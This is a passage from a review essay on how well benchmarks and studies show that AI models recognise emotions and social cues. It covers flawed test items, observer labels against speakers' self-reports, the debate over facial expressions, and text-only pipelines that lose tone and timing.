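The review by Bean and colleagues shows how often researchers supply the evidence needed for each of Kane's steps. Twenty-nine experts read benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 17.1% included any randomly chosen items, so support for generalisation is often weak. For extrapolation, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting. About half (53.4%) presented some evidence of construct validity, but this criterion was lenient, since it counted papers that merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

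These percentages are approximate, because when two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement beyond chance was moderate, averaging 0.524. The review also left out benchmarks that require sound or video, so it does not directly cover most tests of systems that interpret people's behaviour from recordings or live audio and video. Those tests involve extra steps, such as working out who is speaking, and there is no obvious reason to expect better evidence of their validity.

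In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) examined three text benchmarks of social reasoning. SocialIQa has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, ToMi has computer-generated stories about what characters believe, and FauxPas-EAI has 44 short stories, half of which contain a social blunder. Two researchers reviewed every item. They found flaws in 576 of the 1,954 SocialIQa questions they examined (29.5%), including duplicates, implausible answers and questions with more than one reasonable answer.

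The flaws mostly made the models look worse. OpenAI's o1 scored 80% on all the SocialIQa questions and 92% on the 1,378 sound ones. The reported human score, on the uncleaned set, was 87%. By those figures, roughly seven in ten of o1's errors were on flawed questions. Some of the gain could come from the method, because the team also used odd model answers to help find flawed questions, and removing questions that models get wrong automatically raises their scores.

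Scoring also caused problems. In about 30% of the ToMi responses marked as errors, the model gave a correct but less specific answer, such as the room an object was in when the answer key listed the container. On FauxPas-EAI, GPT-4 answered 82% of the questions correctly but got all four right for only 39% of the stories. An abstract could present either figure as GPT-4's ability to recognise a faux pas.

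Mousavi and colleagues then had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each sound SocialIQa question. The models' scores varied considerably, and the team concluded that the benchmark rewards sensitivity to particular wording more than reasoning. The variation weakens generalisation, since a score should not depend on which of several equivalent phrasings the developers chose. It is weaker evidence that the models cannot reason, because people checked only 15% of the rewordings, so some may have changed the meaning, and the team did not test how much human scores vary on the same set. The models are also old, but their age does not affect the faults found in the questions.

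Auditing items by hand takes a lot of work. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, instead looked for patterns across many models and benchmarks. Similarly, when people's scores on several tests rise and fall together, psychologists can use a statistical model to explain them by a smaller number of hidden abilities, called factors. But larger language models tend to do better on almost everything, so the main factor mostly reflects size, and a researcher could easily mistake it for general intelligence.

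Kearns's solution is to put size into the statistical model explicitly. In simplified form:

ability = effect of model size + everything else that affects the ability

benchmark score = effect of the ability + measurement error

On results from a public leaderboard, this approach fitted the data better than ordinary factor models. It also predicted scores on held-out benchmarks better than methods based only on model size and performance. The same technique could show whether a set of empathy benchmarks have anything in common beyond larger models scoring higher on them. If they don't, they are poor evidence of a distinct ability. Finding a shared factor would not show that it is empathy, so someone would still have to work out what it is.

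### The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test

Researchers often give models existing psychology tests instead of writing new questions. These tests have the advantage that many people have already taken them. One of the best known, the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, has 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around a person's eyes, each with four words for mental states. The test-taker picks the word that best fits. Guessing would give a score of about 9, and adults average about 26.

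The designers of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test took the photographs from magazines and settled the answers by agreement among judges. Nobody knows what the people in the pictures were feeling, and many were probably posing. The options also include words such as "despondent" and "aghast", so language models' large vocabularies help them on the test.

Some models do well on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. In *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions From Visual and Textual Data* (2024), Elyoseph, Refoua and colleagues gave it twice to ChatGPT-4, which scored 26 and 27, and to Google's Bard, which scored 10 and 12, close to guessing. In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024), Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues found that GPT-4o outperformed people on this test and on a newer version with more racially diverse faces.

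The claim that these models read mental states from eyes about as well as people do assumes that the test measures that ability in people. In *Construct validity evidence reporting practices for the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 1,461 studies that had used the test. They looked for six kinds of evidence of validity, including whether scores stay stable when people retake the test, whether they correlate with other measures of the same ability, and whether they differ from measures of other abilities. They found none of the six in 63% of the studies. Where researchers did report evidence, it often fell short of accepted standards. Higgins and colleagues concluded that the validity of the scores is largely unsubstantiated.

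The test may still measure something, but using an established human test can't make up for missing evidence about models, because much of that evidence is missing for people too.

A defender of the models might call this a double standard. Psychologists have used the test on people for decades, and employers and doctors rely on other imperfect tests. If a score of 27 is good enough for a person, it should be good enough for a model. The objection is partly right. If the test is weak, researchers should make weaker claims about people as well, and it would be unfair to doubt the test only when a machine does well on it.

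But people who take a test share much besides their score, including similar brains and years of dealing with other people. We can therefore reasonably expect, though not with certainty, that someone who does well on photographs also copes fairly well with living faces. A model may reach the same score in a different way and lack the abilities that usually accompany it in people. Strachan and colleagues found signs of this. When they turned the photographs upside down, GPT-4o did worse than people, and its pattern of errors differed from theirs. It was also more accurate on White faces than on others, whereas the people in the study showed no such difference.

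A system may have an ability even if it reaches its answers differently from people. A thermometer measures temperature better than a hand does, without feeling heat. But how a system reaches its answers affects where it will fail, and therefore how far its test results can be extrapolated. A team can manage without knowing which cues its model uses if it only wants to sort more clips from the same lectures the way its annotators would. If it sells the software to another school, it needs to know, because students there may sit, look and take notes differently.

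## What emotion labels record and what models learn from them

Researchers usually build an emotion benchmark by asking people to watch or listen to recordings and choose a word for what the recorded person is feeling. This word is called an observer label. A self-report is the recorded person's own statement of what they felt or meant. Observer labels are much easier to collect, so most models learn from them and most tests score models against them. Whether a high score is evidence about feelings therefore depends largely on how often the observers were right.

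### Four meanings of "recognising emotion"

A system that "recognises emotion" could be doing any of four tasks, and the right answer can differ from one task to the next. Take the polite smile of a guest who finds the host's story boring, and the scowl of a student working through a hard problem:

| Task | The polite smile | The scowl of concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the facial movement | Raised lip corners | Lowered brows |
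| Predict what observers will say | Probably "happy" | Often "angry" |
| Predict what the person reports | "A bit bored" | "Focused" |
| Detect what the person feels | Boredom, perhaps with irritation the guest would not admit | Absorption, perhaps with worry the student has not noticed |

For the first task, psychologists have the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers each visible facial movement, such as 12 for raising the lip corners and 4 for lowering the brows. Coders who disagree can settle the matter by looking at the recording again, without a theory of emotion. A product sometimes needs only to detect the movement, whatever the person feels. According to Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026), a Canon subsidiary in Beijing set its office doors in 2020 to open in response to a smile.

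According to the same article, emotion-recognition software rated the Mona Lisa 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry in 2005. Nobody can ask the sitter what she felt, so these figures can only describe how closely the painted face resembles faces that people had associated with those words.

A model that answers "happy" for the polite smile succeeds at the second task and fails at the third. The fourth is harder to test because nobody can measure a feeling directly. Self-reports are usually the best evidence available, but people forget, lack the right word or prefer not to admit what they felt. A claim to detect feelings therefore needs several kinds of evidence that agree, just as a test of anxiety does. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach in its review of 30 papers. It treats emotion tasks as measures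 of different behaviours and examines what each can establish.

### Whether faces reveal feelings

Many commercial systems have assumed that each emotion has its own facial expression. In 2018, Microsoft's website described emotions such as anger and disgust as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) call this the common view and test it against published research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The Association for Psychological Science had commissioned the review from five scientists in different theoretical camps. The association's *Members in the Media* quotes Barrett as saying that they had not been sure they could agree, but did.

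We could infer an emotion from a face only if three conditions held, and Barrett and colleagues found problems with all of them. People would have to make the same facial movements reliably when they felt the same emotion. Those movements would have to be specific to that emotion, so that people seldom made them for other reasons. Both patterns would have to hold across situations, individuals and cultures.

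People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 25% of the time on average, as Barrett explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. At other times they might cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp, so a system that relied only on scowls to detect anger would miss it about three quarters of the time.

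People also scowl when they are concentrating or confused. Suppose someone is angry in 100 of 2,000 moments, and scowls in 25% of the angry moments and 5% of the others. Only the 25% comes from research. That person would scowl 25 times in anger and 95 times for other reasons. A program that detected scowls perfectly and reported anger each time would be wrong in 79% of its reports.

Evidence on generality across contexts and cultures is more limited. The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a summary of the review, mentions that Trobriand Islanders took the supposed expression of fear as a sign of intent to attack. But Barrett and colleagues mainly object that researchers have not studied context and culture enough. This gap is a good reason not to assume that a system will work in a new setting, but it does not show that the system will fail there.

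The review accepts that facial movements convey a range of information and matter for social communication. Its argument concerns only faces. A multimodal language model may also receive the person's words, voice and surroundings, so it could do better than a system that receives only a face, but its developers would need to show that it does.

Researchers who find regularities in expression reply that each emotion has a typical set of facial movements and that real expressions vary around it. This is the basic-emotion approach, associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman. An angry person may leave out one movement or add another. These researchers attribute larger departures, such as smiling in anger, to separate processes, including social rules about what to show, attempts to hide a feeling, and cultural "dialects" of expression. Keltner and Cordaro, who are sympathetic to this view, wrote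 in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of movements and every experience of an emotion. Researchers also partly agree on what the typical expressions are. Barrett and colleagues tabulate several published descriptions of the angry face, which all include lowered brows but differ on the eyelids and lips.

This reply may well save the theory, but it is a much weaker defence of the products. If people can mask the typical expression, a system that receives only the face cannot tell whether they have done so. The two sides disagree about why faces vary, but how much they vary matters more to a developer.

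One study tried to avoid masking by using professional actors, who posed for 604 photographs that each portrayed a described scenario. Northeastern Global News' *You can't determine emotion from someone's facial movements* explains that three experts coded the facial movements, and machine learning then searched for a consistent pattern in each of 13 emotion categories. According to the abstract, which Bownds (2021) reprints, only fear, happiness and surprise were moderately reliable and specific. This gives the basic-emotion view some support, but not for anger, sadness and disgust, which matter most to many applications. When other people judged the photographs, their answers depended partly on whether they had read the scenario. Because the actors were performing, the study is evidence about how skilled people portray emotions and only indirect evidence about how people look when they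 feel them.

Others have tried to combine the two positions. A forum post, *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, argues that people have innate reactions controlled by the hypothalamus and brainstem, as well as learned emotion concepts in the cortex. A laugh could then be innate even if the concept of embarrassment is not. Van Heijst and colleagues tried to reconcile the positions differently, using basic emotion theory to explain states of the body. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) responded in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, and the dispute continues.

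Machine learning has also not settled whether feelings come in distinct categories, as Barrett explains in the November 2026 Northeastern Global News article, which INDIA New England News' *Can AI Really Read Human Emotions?* (2026) reported as "a new analysis". One reason is that a program trained to sort faces into six categories will put every face into one of the six. *Labels and Emotions* compares such a system to an answering machine because it repeatedly answers the question of which emotion a face expresses. High accuracy shows that the program has learned the categories its trainers chose, but it is not evidence that feelings come in those categories.

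### Speakers' own reports

Some systems rely on speech rather than faces. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested whether models that learn from observers can predict what speakers say they felt. They looked at two dimensions of emotion, activation (calm to excited) and valence (negative to positive).

They used three collections of English speech:

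- **MSP-Podcast**, for training, has 151,654 segments of podcast conversation from 2,172 speakers, with observer labels.
- **IEMOCAP**, for testing, has acted conversations. For 2,411 short segments, the speakers rated their own emotion after watching the recording.
- **MuSE**, also for testing, has 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each. The speakers rated their emotion immediately afterwards.

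The models were WavLM, which processes sound, and Longformer and ModernBERT, which process transcripts. The team also gave transcripts to two large language models without training them for the task, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2ρσ_xσ_y / (σ_x² + σ_y² + (μ_x − μ_y)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation between the predictions x and the ratings y, σ is the spread of each set and μ is its average. A value of 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no agreement. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the CCC is lower when a model's ratings rise and fall with the speaker's but are always too high.

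| Test | Observers with speakers | WavLM with observers | WavLM with speakers | Longformer with observers | Longformer with speakers | gpt-oss-20B with speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, activation | −0.18 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| IEMOCAP, activation | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

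For activation in MuSE, WavLM predicted fairly well how excited a speaker would sound to observers, but its predictions had almost no relation to how excited the speakers said they were. The observers' ratings matched the speakers' own reports no better. Better training on the same labels would not help, because even a model that copied the observers perfectly would have failed to predict what the speakers reported.

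For valence, the models predicted the speakers' reports about as well as the observers did. But Longformer's predictions agreed with the observers' ratings about twice as well as with the speakers' reports (0.62 against 0.32), so the 0.62 figure alone would greatly overstate how well the model predicts what speakers report.

These comparisons are inexact because observers rated segments of about 12 seconds, while speakers gave one rating for a whole monologue. El-Tawil and colleagues averaged the models' ratings over each monologue's segments, but activation stayed near zero.

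On valence, the language models performed much like the specialised ones, and gpt-oss-20B was statistically level with the best model on both test sets despite having no training for the task. On activation, it did much worse than WavLM on IEMOCAP, probably in large part because listeners judge activation mainly by the voice and the language model had only the words. (Qwen3-32B did slightly worse on IEMOCAP and gave too many invalid answers on the full MuSE monologues to be scored.) A model that receives the sound directly might predict observers' activation ratings better, but on MuSE that would not bring it closer to the speakers' own ratings.

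Agreement was higher in IEMOCAP for every model. El-Tawil and colleagues think this is partly because its speakers rated themselves afterwards. A speaker who has watched the recording has also observed their own face and voice, and may adjust the rating to match. So self-reports differ, and those closest to an observer's view may be the easiest to predict.

Further training on self-reports did not reliably improve the models' scores. When El-Tawil and colleagues trained the three specialised models further on the IEMOCAP self-reports and tested them again on MuSE, Longformer's valence score rose slightly, to 0.34, but WavLM's fell from 0.26 to 0.04, which they attribute to IEMOCAP's acted speech. The best activation score was still only 0.13. As far as they know, IEMOCAP and MuSE are the only audio datasets with self-reports on these dimensions, so researchers have little else to train on.

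The most hopeful result is that gpt-oss-20B's valence ratings agreed best with speakers' own ratings when the topic seemed to matter most to the speaker. The same model rated each sample's personal significance from 1 to 5, based partly on whether the speaker was describing something real or hypothetical. In MuSE, agreement on valence was 0.8 for the most significant samples, 0.49 at the next level and nearly zero at the two lowest. In IEMOCAP, it was 0.7 at the highest level and about 0.25 at the lowest. The proposed explanation is that people show their feelings more openly when they talk about things that matter to them.

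That is plausible, but the same language model chose the significant samples and predicted the emotion in them. It may have rated a sample as significant because the speaker stated a feeling clearly, in which case the result would mean only that clear statements are easy to interpret. The researchers checked a random 10% of the significance ratings for obvious errors, and found almost no correlation between significance and valence. But there would also be no correlation if significant topics were a mix of very good and very bad ones, and such extremes would raise the CCC because strong feelings are easier to agree on than mild ones. Ratings of significance from the speakers themselves would be a better test.

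### Feelings in people's own words

People also describe their feelings unprompted, and Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used such descriptions instead of observer labels in *Fluent but Unfeeling*. They collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people named their own emotion with phrases such as "I feel" or "I am". They then hid the emotion word and had 14 language models fill the gap from the rest of the post. The posts averaged 259 words and contained 251 different emotion words, compared with 27 or fewer categories in the earlier datasets they list.

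The models rarely produced the exact word. To credit near misses, the team also broke each word down into eight basic emotions, such as joy, fear and trust, along with positive and negative sentiment. Some models captured the basic emotions behind a word they had missed. Showing the models examples also helped. When the team read the answers more closely, they found that models could choose a word that fitted the textbook definition of an emotion but sometimes considered the particular circumstances less than the writer had.

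In one post, the writer has got a part in a film. Most people would be delighted, but the writer has no acting experience and worries that the director will find out, and the hidden word is "afraid". A model that predicted the usual emotion would get this wrong. A model that answered "terrified" would also fail an exact match, though few readers would call that a misunderstanding, so the measure based on basic emotions is more informative. The newest models tested were of GPT-4o's generation, and current ones may do better. But older public posts are not an ideal test for current models, which may have been trained on them.

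The task is also easier in one respect than interpreting a recording. People who write about their problems want readers to understand them, so they explain what happened. A student in a lecture or a customer at a counter usually gives no such explanation.

### What a single label hides

Observers often disagree with each other. Suppose ten annotators watch a student laugh briefly after giving a wrong answer. Four choose "amused", three choose "nervous" and three choose "embarrassed". Most benchmarks would record "amused", the most common answer, as correct.

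Six of the ten annotators chose something other than "amused", and all six thought the student was uncomfortable. The single label is therefore positive, although most annotators saw something negative. A model that answers "nervous" gets no credit, just like one that answers "furious". The clip also has the same label in the data as one that all ten annotators called "amused", so the disagreement is lost.

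A benchmark can instead keep the whole distribution of annotators' labels: 40% amused, 30% nervous and 30% embarrassed. Suppose one model predicts 50%, 30% and 20%, and another predicts 100% amused. Both are correct when scored against the single label "amused". But matching the annotators' distribution would require shifting 10 percentage points between emotions in the first prediction and 60 in the second. In terms of Kane's argument, comparing distributions is a better scoring step.

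For *MultiEmo-Bench*, Chen, Furusawa and colleagues (2026) relabelled 10,344 images from older datasets. The original annotators saw one suggested emotion at a time and confirmed or rejected it, so an image that evoked several emotions could end up with a minor one as its only label. The new annotators, 20 per image, could choose any number of eight emotions, or none. For a small test set, the team collected 193 responses per image. The results from 20 people correlated with these at 0.836, so 20 annotators give a reasonable picture of the spread of responses in the larger group.

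The most popular emotion matched the old label for only 48.49% of the images. That figure exaggerates how often the old labels are wrong in general, because the team chose about half of the images from cases where at least one of three models rejected the old label. But on 120 images where the old and new labels differed, 57% of people's responses favoured the new label and 30% the old one. Some of the models' apparent errors in earlier tests were therefore probably errors in the old labels. Even with the new labels, more than 10 of the 20 annotators chose the same emotion for fewer than half of the images.

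MultiEmo-Bench records the emotions that viewers feel when they look at an image, which can easily differ from those of the people in it. Images with the old label "anger" received an average of 7.2 votes for fear and 4.8 for anger, perhaps because angry people are frightening. Viewers report their own feelings, so they may all be right even when they disagree. The ten annotators of the laughing student were judging someone else's feelings, so all ten could be wrong. A distribution of their answers would preserve their uncertainty but would not show what the student felt.

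### Benchmark scores

*MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 multimodal models on 6,500 video clips from existing datasets. The eight tasks include recognising emotion in laboratory recordings, everyday footage and noisy clips, as well as inferring intentions. The models chose from a list of labels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best recognition score, 39.3%, and the average was 29.4%.

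| Model | Input besides text | Recognition score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Video | 39.3% |
| Audio-Reasoner | Sound | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Video | 36.3% |
| HumanOmni | Video and sound | 36.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Video | 28.8% |
| GPT-4o | Video | 27.8% |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are not a guide to what the best models can do in late 2026. Newer models might not do better, though, as Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o could outperform the later GPT-5.1 at predicting viewers' emotions.

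A score of 39.3% is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues took their labels from the existing datasets, so a model may lose marks for an answer that many observers would have accepted. On clips with several correct labels, the score is the share of those labels that the model found. As defined, it has no penalty for wrong labels, so a model could gain marks by listing more emotions. The best model also worked without sound, although tone of voice can contradict words. The low scores are good evidence that the models of 2025 did not reliably reproduce these datasets' labels, but weaker evidence of how well the models could judge feelings. A score of 90% would have the same limitation.

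### Choosing the odd one out of three videos

Perhaps the most impressive positive evidence comes from a study that used no emotion labels in its main task. Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, had two models compare 2,180 short videos chosen to evoke emotion. In each trial, a model picked which of three videos differed most in emotional content from the other two. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL made 7.1 million choices from the videos themselves, and Meta's Llama 3.1, which processes only text, made more than 5.5 million from written descriptions.

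There are about 1.7 billion ways to choose three videos from 2,180, so even 7.1 million trials cover only 0.4% of them. To work out the structure behind the choices, the team gave each video a list of 30 numbers, none of them negative, and had a program adjust the numbers until they predicted the choices well. In the usual form of this method, the probability that video k is the odd one out is

P(k) = exp(x_i · x_j) / [exp(x_i · x_j) + exp(x_i · x_k) + exp(x_j · x_k)]

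Here x_i is the list of numbers for video i, and x_i · x_j multiplies the matching numbers in two lists and adds the products. The result is large when two videos score highly on the same dimensions. If videos i and j are much more similar to each other than either is to k, the formula gives k a high probability. The method also pushes most numbers towards zero, so each dimension describes a fairly distinct group of videos. The team stopped at 30 dimensions because more did not improve the predictions.

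The dimensions had no preset meanings, so the researchers interpreted them by comparing each one with ratings that people had given the same videos for 34 emotion categories, such as adoration, and 14 broader qualities, such as valence. Both models had a dimension for cute animals, which matched adoration, and another for victories, which matched triumph. Qwen2-VL also separated romance from sexual desire, but Llama did not. The researchers counted a dimension as interpretable if it correlated at more than 0.1 with any of the 48 ratings, which is a very lenient threshold. A stricter test used each video's position on the dimensions to predict its main emotion category. The right category was among the top three guesses for about 70% of videos with Qwen2-VL and 72% with Llama, compared with about 9% for random guessing.

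The models' dimensions often mixed several emotions. One of Qwen2-VL's, for example, correlated with anxiety, excitement and fear. This fits research by Cowen and Keltner, who found 27 categories of emotional experience that shade into one another. Qwen2-VL's representation of each video was simpler than the one derived from human ratings. One to four dimensions accounted for most of the model's choices about a given video, compared with six to ten for the dimensions the team derived from the ratings.

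Du and colleagues then compared the dimensions with brain scans of five people who had watched the videos. For every pair of videos, they calculated how similar the videos were according to the model and how similar the brain activity was, then checked whether the two sets of similarities matched. Qwen2-VL's similarities matched the brain activity better than Llama's did, and better than similarities based on human ratings, even when the researchers combined both kinds of rating.

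Du and colleagues conclude that rating scales distort people's emotions and that comparisons capture them more faithfully. Their experiment can't establish this, because no people made the comparisons and the "human" choices were simulated from the earlier ratings. The model and the human benchmark therefore differed in both who judged the videos and how, and either difference could explain the result. Having people choose the odd one out, at least for a smaller set of videos, would separate these explanations.

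Qwen2-VL's access to the videos may also explain part of the advantage. Its match with brain activity was especially good in several areas, including the higher visual cortex. Some of the similarity may come from what the videos show, such as animals, faces or crashes, rather than from the emotions they evoke. The team combined category ratings with broader ones to make the human benchmark more informative, but neither kind records the visual details.

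Comparisons between emotion ratings and brain activity can also depend on the method. Westlin, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Theory-Laden Observations in the Brain Basis of Emotional Experience*, reanalysed data from a study that had linked brain patterns to a group's average ratings of 34 emotion categories. Using a method that assumed less about the categories in advance, they did not find the original links but did find considerable variation between individuals. That doesn't refute Du and colleagues' result, but with only five people it would be risky to treat an average match as evidence of how the brain itself organises emotion. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* similarly cautions that a pattern in a model's responses does not by itself establish a matching structure inside the model.

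Even so, the choices were consistent enough to predict new ones, and they grouped the videos in ways that people recognise. This is hard to explain unless the models have organised knowledge of emotion, including which situations tend to evoke similar feelings. A system needs something like this knowledge to guess that a missed train and a lost wallet are likely to upset people in similar ways.

But knowing what a situation usually evokes is different from knowing what a particular person feels in it. Each video stays in the same place on the model's map whoever is watching. One person watching a mid-air bicycle stunt may be thrilled and another terrified, and a dimension that combines anxiety, excitement and fear fits both. To test accuracy about individuals, researchers would have to film the viewers, ask each what they felt, and check whether the model could tell the thrilled viewer from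 the terrified one.

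## How much of a person's behaviour reaches the language model

A language model can use only the cues it receives, and most of the systems Liu and colleagues reviewed give it only text or text with still images.

### A sarcastic "great job"

Suppose Ana tells her colleague Ben that she has sent the budget to the wrong client. Ben says nothing for two seconds, rolls his eyes, and says "great job" in a flat voice with a half-smile. A typical modality-to-text pipeline would process a recording of this in five steps:

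1. A speech recogniser transcribes the words, often with a time for each one.
2. Another program works out who spoke.
3. A face-analysis program lists facial movements, such as a raised lip corner.
4. A captioning program describes the scene in a sentence, or the software saves a still frame every few seconds.
5. The software puts all this into a prompt with an instruction, such as to describe Ben's reaction, and the language model generates an answer.

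| Cue | In the transcript | In the caption | In the still frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words | Kept | Usually lost | Lost |
| The two-second pause | Lost, unless the software passes on the timings | Lost | Lost |
| The flat voice | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| The eye-roll | Lost | Kept only if the captioning program mentions it | Kept only if the frame falls at the right moment |
| The half-smile | Lost | Perhaps "a man smiling" | Kept, but not how it started or ended |

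With one frame every two seconds, an eye-roll lasting half a second has a one in four chance of appearing in a frame. The model might still infer sarcasm, because praise is an odd response to a mistake. But if Ana had only said that she had sent the budget, Ben's "great job" could be sincere or sarcastic, and the transcript would be the same either way.

Liu and colleagues counted 109 systems that take in video and 89 that take in sound, but in 85% of the papers neither reaches the core language model. The model receives only text in 77 of the 176 papers, and only text and still images in another 72. Text is among its inputs in 171 papers. In 99 papers, the system's output is only text.

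About 41 papers analyse vocal cues such as tone, so at least 48 of the 89 systems that take in sound presumably use it mainly for the words. About 39 papers analyse faces or gaze.

Researchers still build such pipelines. *SMILE-Next* (2026), a project on explaining laughter, uses a speech recogniser, a program that detects who is speaking, and a caption for each video segment.

### Which component deserves the credit

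Several programs contribute when the system reports that Ben was being sarcastic. The face-analysis program finds the half-smile, another program attributes it to Ben, and the language model infers sarcasm from a phrase such as "raised lip corner". The system can fairly be said to have detected sarcasm, but the language model can't fairly be said to read faces. With a different face-analysis program, the same language model might get the answer wrong.

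A single accuracy score can't show how much each part of a system contributed. To find out, a team could test the system as it is, then with cues that people have corrected by hand, and then with a simple rule in place of the language model. Suppose the scores were 60%, 85% and 58%. Most of the errors would then come from the cue-detection tools, and the language model would be barely better than the rule. *Omni-MMSI*, which removed the ready-made cues that earlier studies had supplied, suggests that cue detection is often the source of most errors.

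### Two early studies and the value of sound

Liu and colleagues draw on two studies from 2023 to argue that sound matters. *SMILE* (Hyun, Sung-Bin and colleagues, 2023) had language models explain why an audience laughed. The team converted 887 clips from TED talks and sitcoms into text that combined the transcript, captions, the speaker's three most prominent facial movements, and numbers for the voice's pitch, loudness, jitter and shimmer. Jitter and shimmer measure small irregularities in the voice. The team had first tried phrases such as "high pitch", but found no objective cut-off because what counts as high depends on the speaker and the context.

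They then trained one version of GPT-3 on all these cues and another on the transcripts alone. Crowdworkers preferred the explanation from the version with all the cues for 72.2% of the test clips. Liu and colleagues conclude that even a crude numerical substitute for the voice significantly improved the results. But the preferred version also had facial movements and captions, so the comparison doesn't show how much the voice contributed, if anything. Some of the jokes depended on something visible, such as a cartoon on a speaker's slide. A third version, trained on only the transcripts and the voice numbers, would have isolated the effect of the voice.

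The training data may also have favoured the version with all the cues, because GPT-3.5 drafted possible explanations from the same text descriptions before annotators picked and corrected them. Even with every cue, the model could give the wrong reason for laughter. In one sitcom clip, a character only pretends to be startled by a friend, but the model attributed the laughter to his surprise and high-pitched response.

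The study also helps explain why pipelines became popular. In 76% of cases, crowdworkers preferred the explanations of a language model trained on the text descriptions to those of a model trained on the video itself.

In *Can Language Models Learn to Listen?*, Ng, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to generate the facial reactions of one listener, the television presenter Trevor Noah, from the speaker's words and their timings, without any sound. Crowdworkers preferred the results to those of an earlier model, which received the speaker's voice and movements, 55.7% of the time. With 47 clips and three judgements of each, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so there may have been no real preference. The earlier model also represented faces less expressively. The team had chosen clips with strong moments, such as jokes and sad stories, where the words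 probably matter most.

The transcripts also retained some information about timing. A speech recogniser had added punctuation, probably based partly on pauses and intonation. About 51% of the statements just before a nod included punctuation, compared with 15% of those with no nod. When the team replaced all the words with one repeated symbol, keeping the punctuation made the listener's reactions fit the speaker better.

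Liu and colleagues cite this study to show that a text-only method fails on sarcastic jokes in which the tone contradicts the words. However, Ng and colleagues attribute those failures to the missing facial movements, and mention the voice as something that can prompt a nod. *Affective Faces for Goal-Driven Dyadic Communication* (2023) calls using only the speaker's words "often a fruitful simplification", but describes a similar problem: when a speaker joked at their own expense with a big smile, the system predicted a far too serious listener. These studies are good evidence that words carry a lot of social information and that faces sometimes change what the words mean, but they contain very little direct evidence about sound.

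### Models that receive the sound

An omni-model receives the sound itself, so Ben's flat voice at least enters the model. But it may have little effect on the answer.

*Represented but Ignored* (2026) examines where models lose prosody, the melody, rhythm and loudness of speech. It uses probes, small classifiers that try to recover a property from a model's internal numbers. In three models, probes could still recover both intonation and vocal emotion from what the audio component passed to the language model, so this information was not lost before it reached the language model.

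*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) tested models on items where the text and the voice pointed to different answers about emotion, the speaker's identity, or sarcasm and pacing. Six models followed the text 78% of the time on average, and 86% without the sarcasm items.

Audio helps models somewhat in detecting sarcasm. In *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026), adding audio to the transcript raised the average scores of two omni-models by 1.0 to 6.8 percentage points in English and Chinese. Neither model could reliably detect sarcasm from prosody alone.

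Models may also do better if they first put what they perceive into words. An, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* that omni-models often fail to express information from sound or images even when they have perceived it correctly. Having seven models write down what they perceived before answering improved performance by 7.29%. This resembles the old pipeline, except that the model still has the original recording when it answers.

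### When words and tone conflict

Researchers often create conflicts between words and voice on purpose. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, instead measured how much the two conflict in existing recordings. They rated each utterance twice on valence, arousal (another name for activation) and dominance (how much in control the speaker seems). One set of ratings came from a dictionary that scores individual words, and the other from a program that analyses the voice. The conflict is the distance between them:

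distance = √[(V_w − V_s)² + (A_w − A_s)² + (D_w − D_s)²]

V, A and D are the three ratings. The letter w marks ratings from the words, and s marks ratings from the sound. "Great job" said in a flat, bored voice should produce a large distance, because the words are positive and the voice is not. A statistical model then converted each distance into a probability that the utterance belonged to a high-conflict group.

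The models tested on emotion recognition were OpenAI's GPT-audio, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and Zhipu AI's GLM-4-Voice. The table gives the main results for GPT-audio as odds ratios. A value above 1 means that errors were more likely when the conflict score was one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for the emotion, the length of the utterance and other factors.

| Recordings | Utterances | With text and sound | With text only |
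|---|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE'05, acted sentences written to express an emotion | 1,287 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| MELD, dialogue from the sitcom *Friends* | 2,074 | 1.15 | 1.11 (not significant) |
| CMU-MOSEI, unscripted opinion videos | 4,211 | 1.20 | 1.22 |

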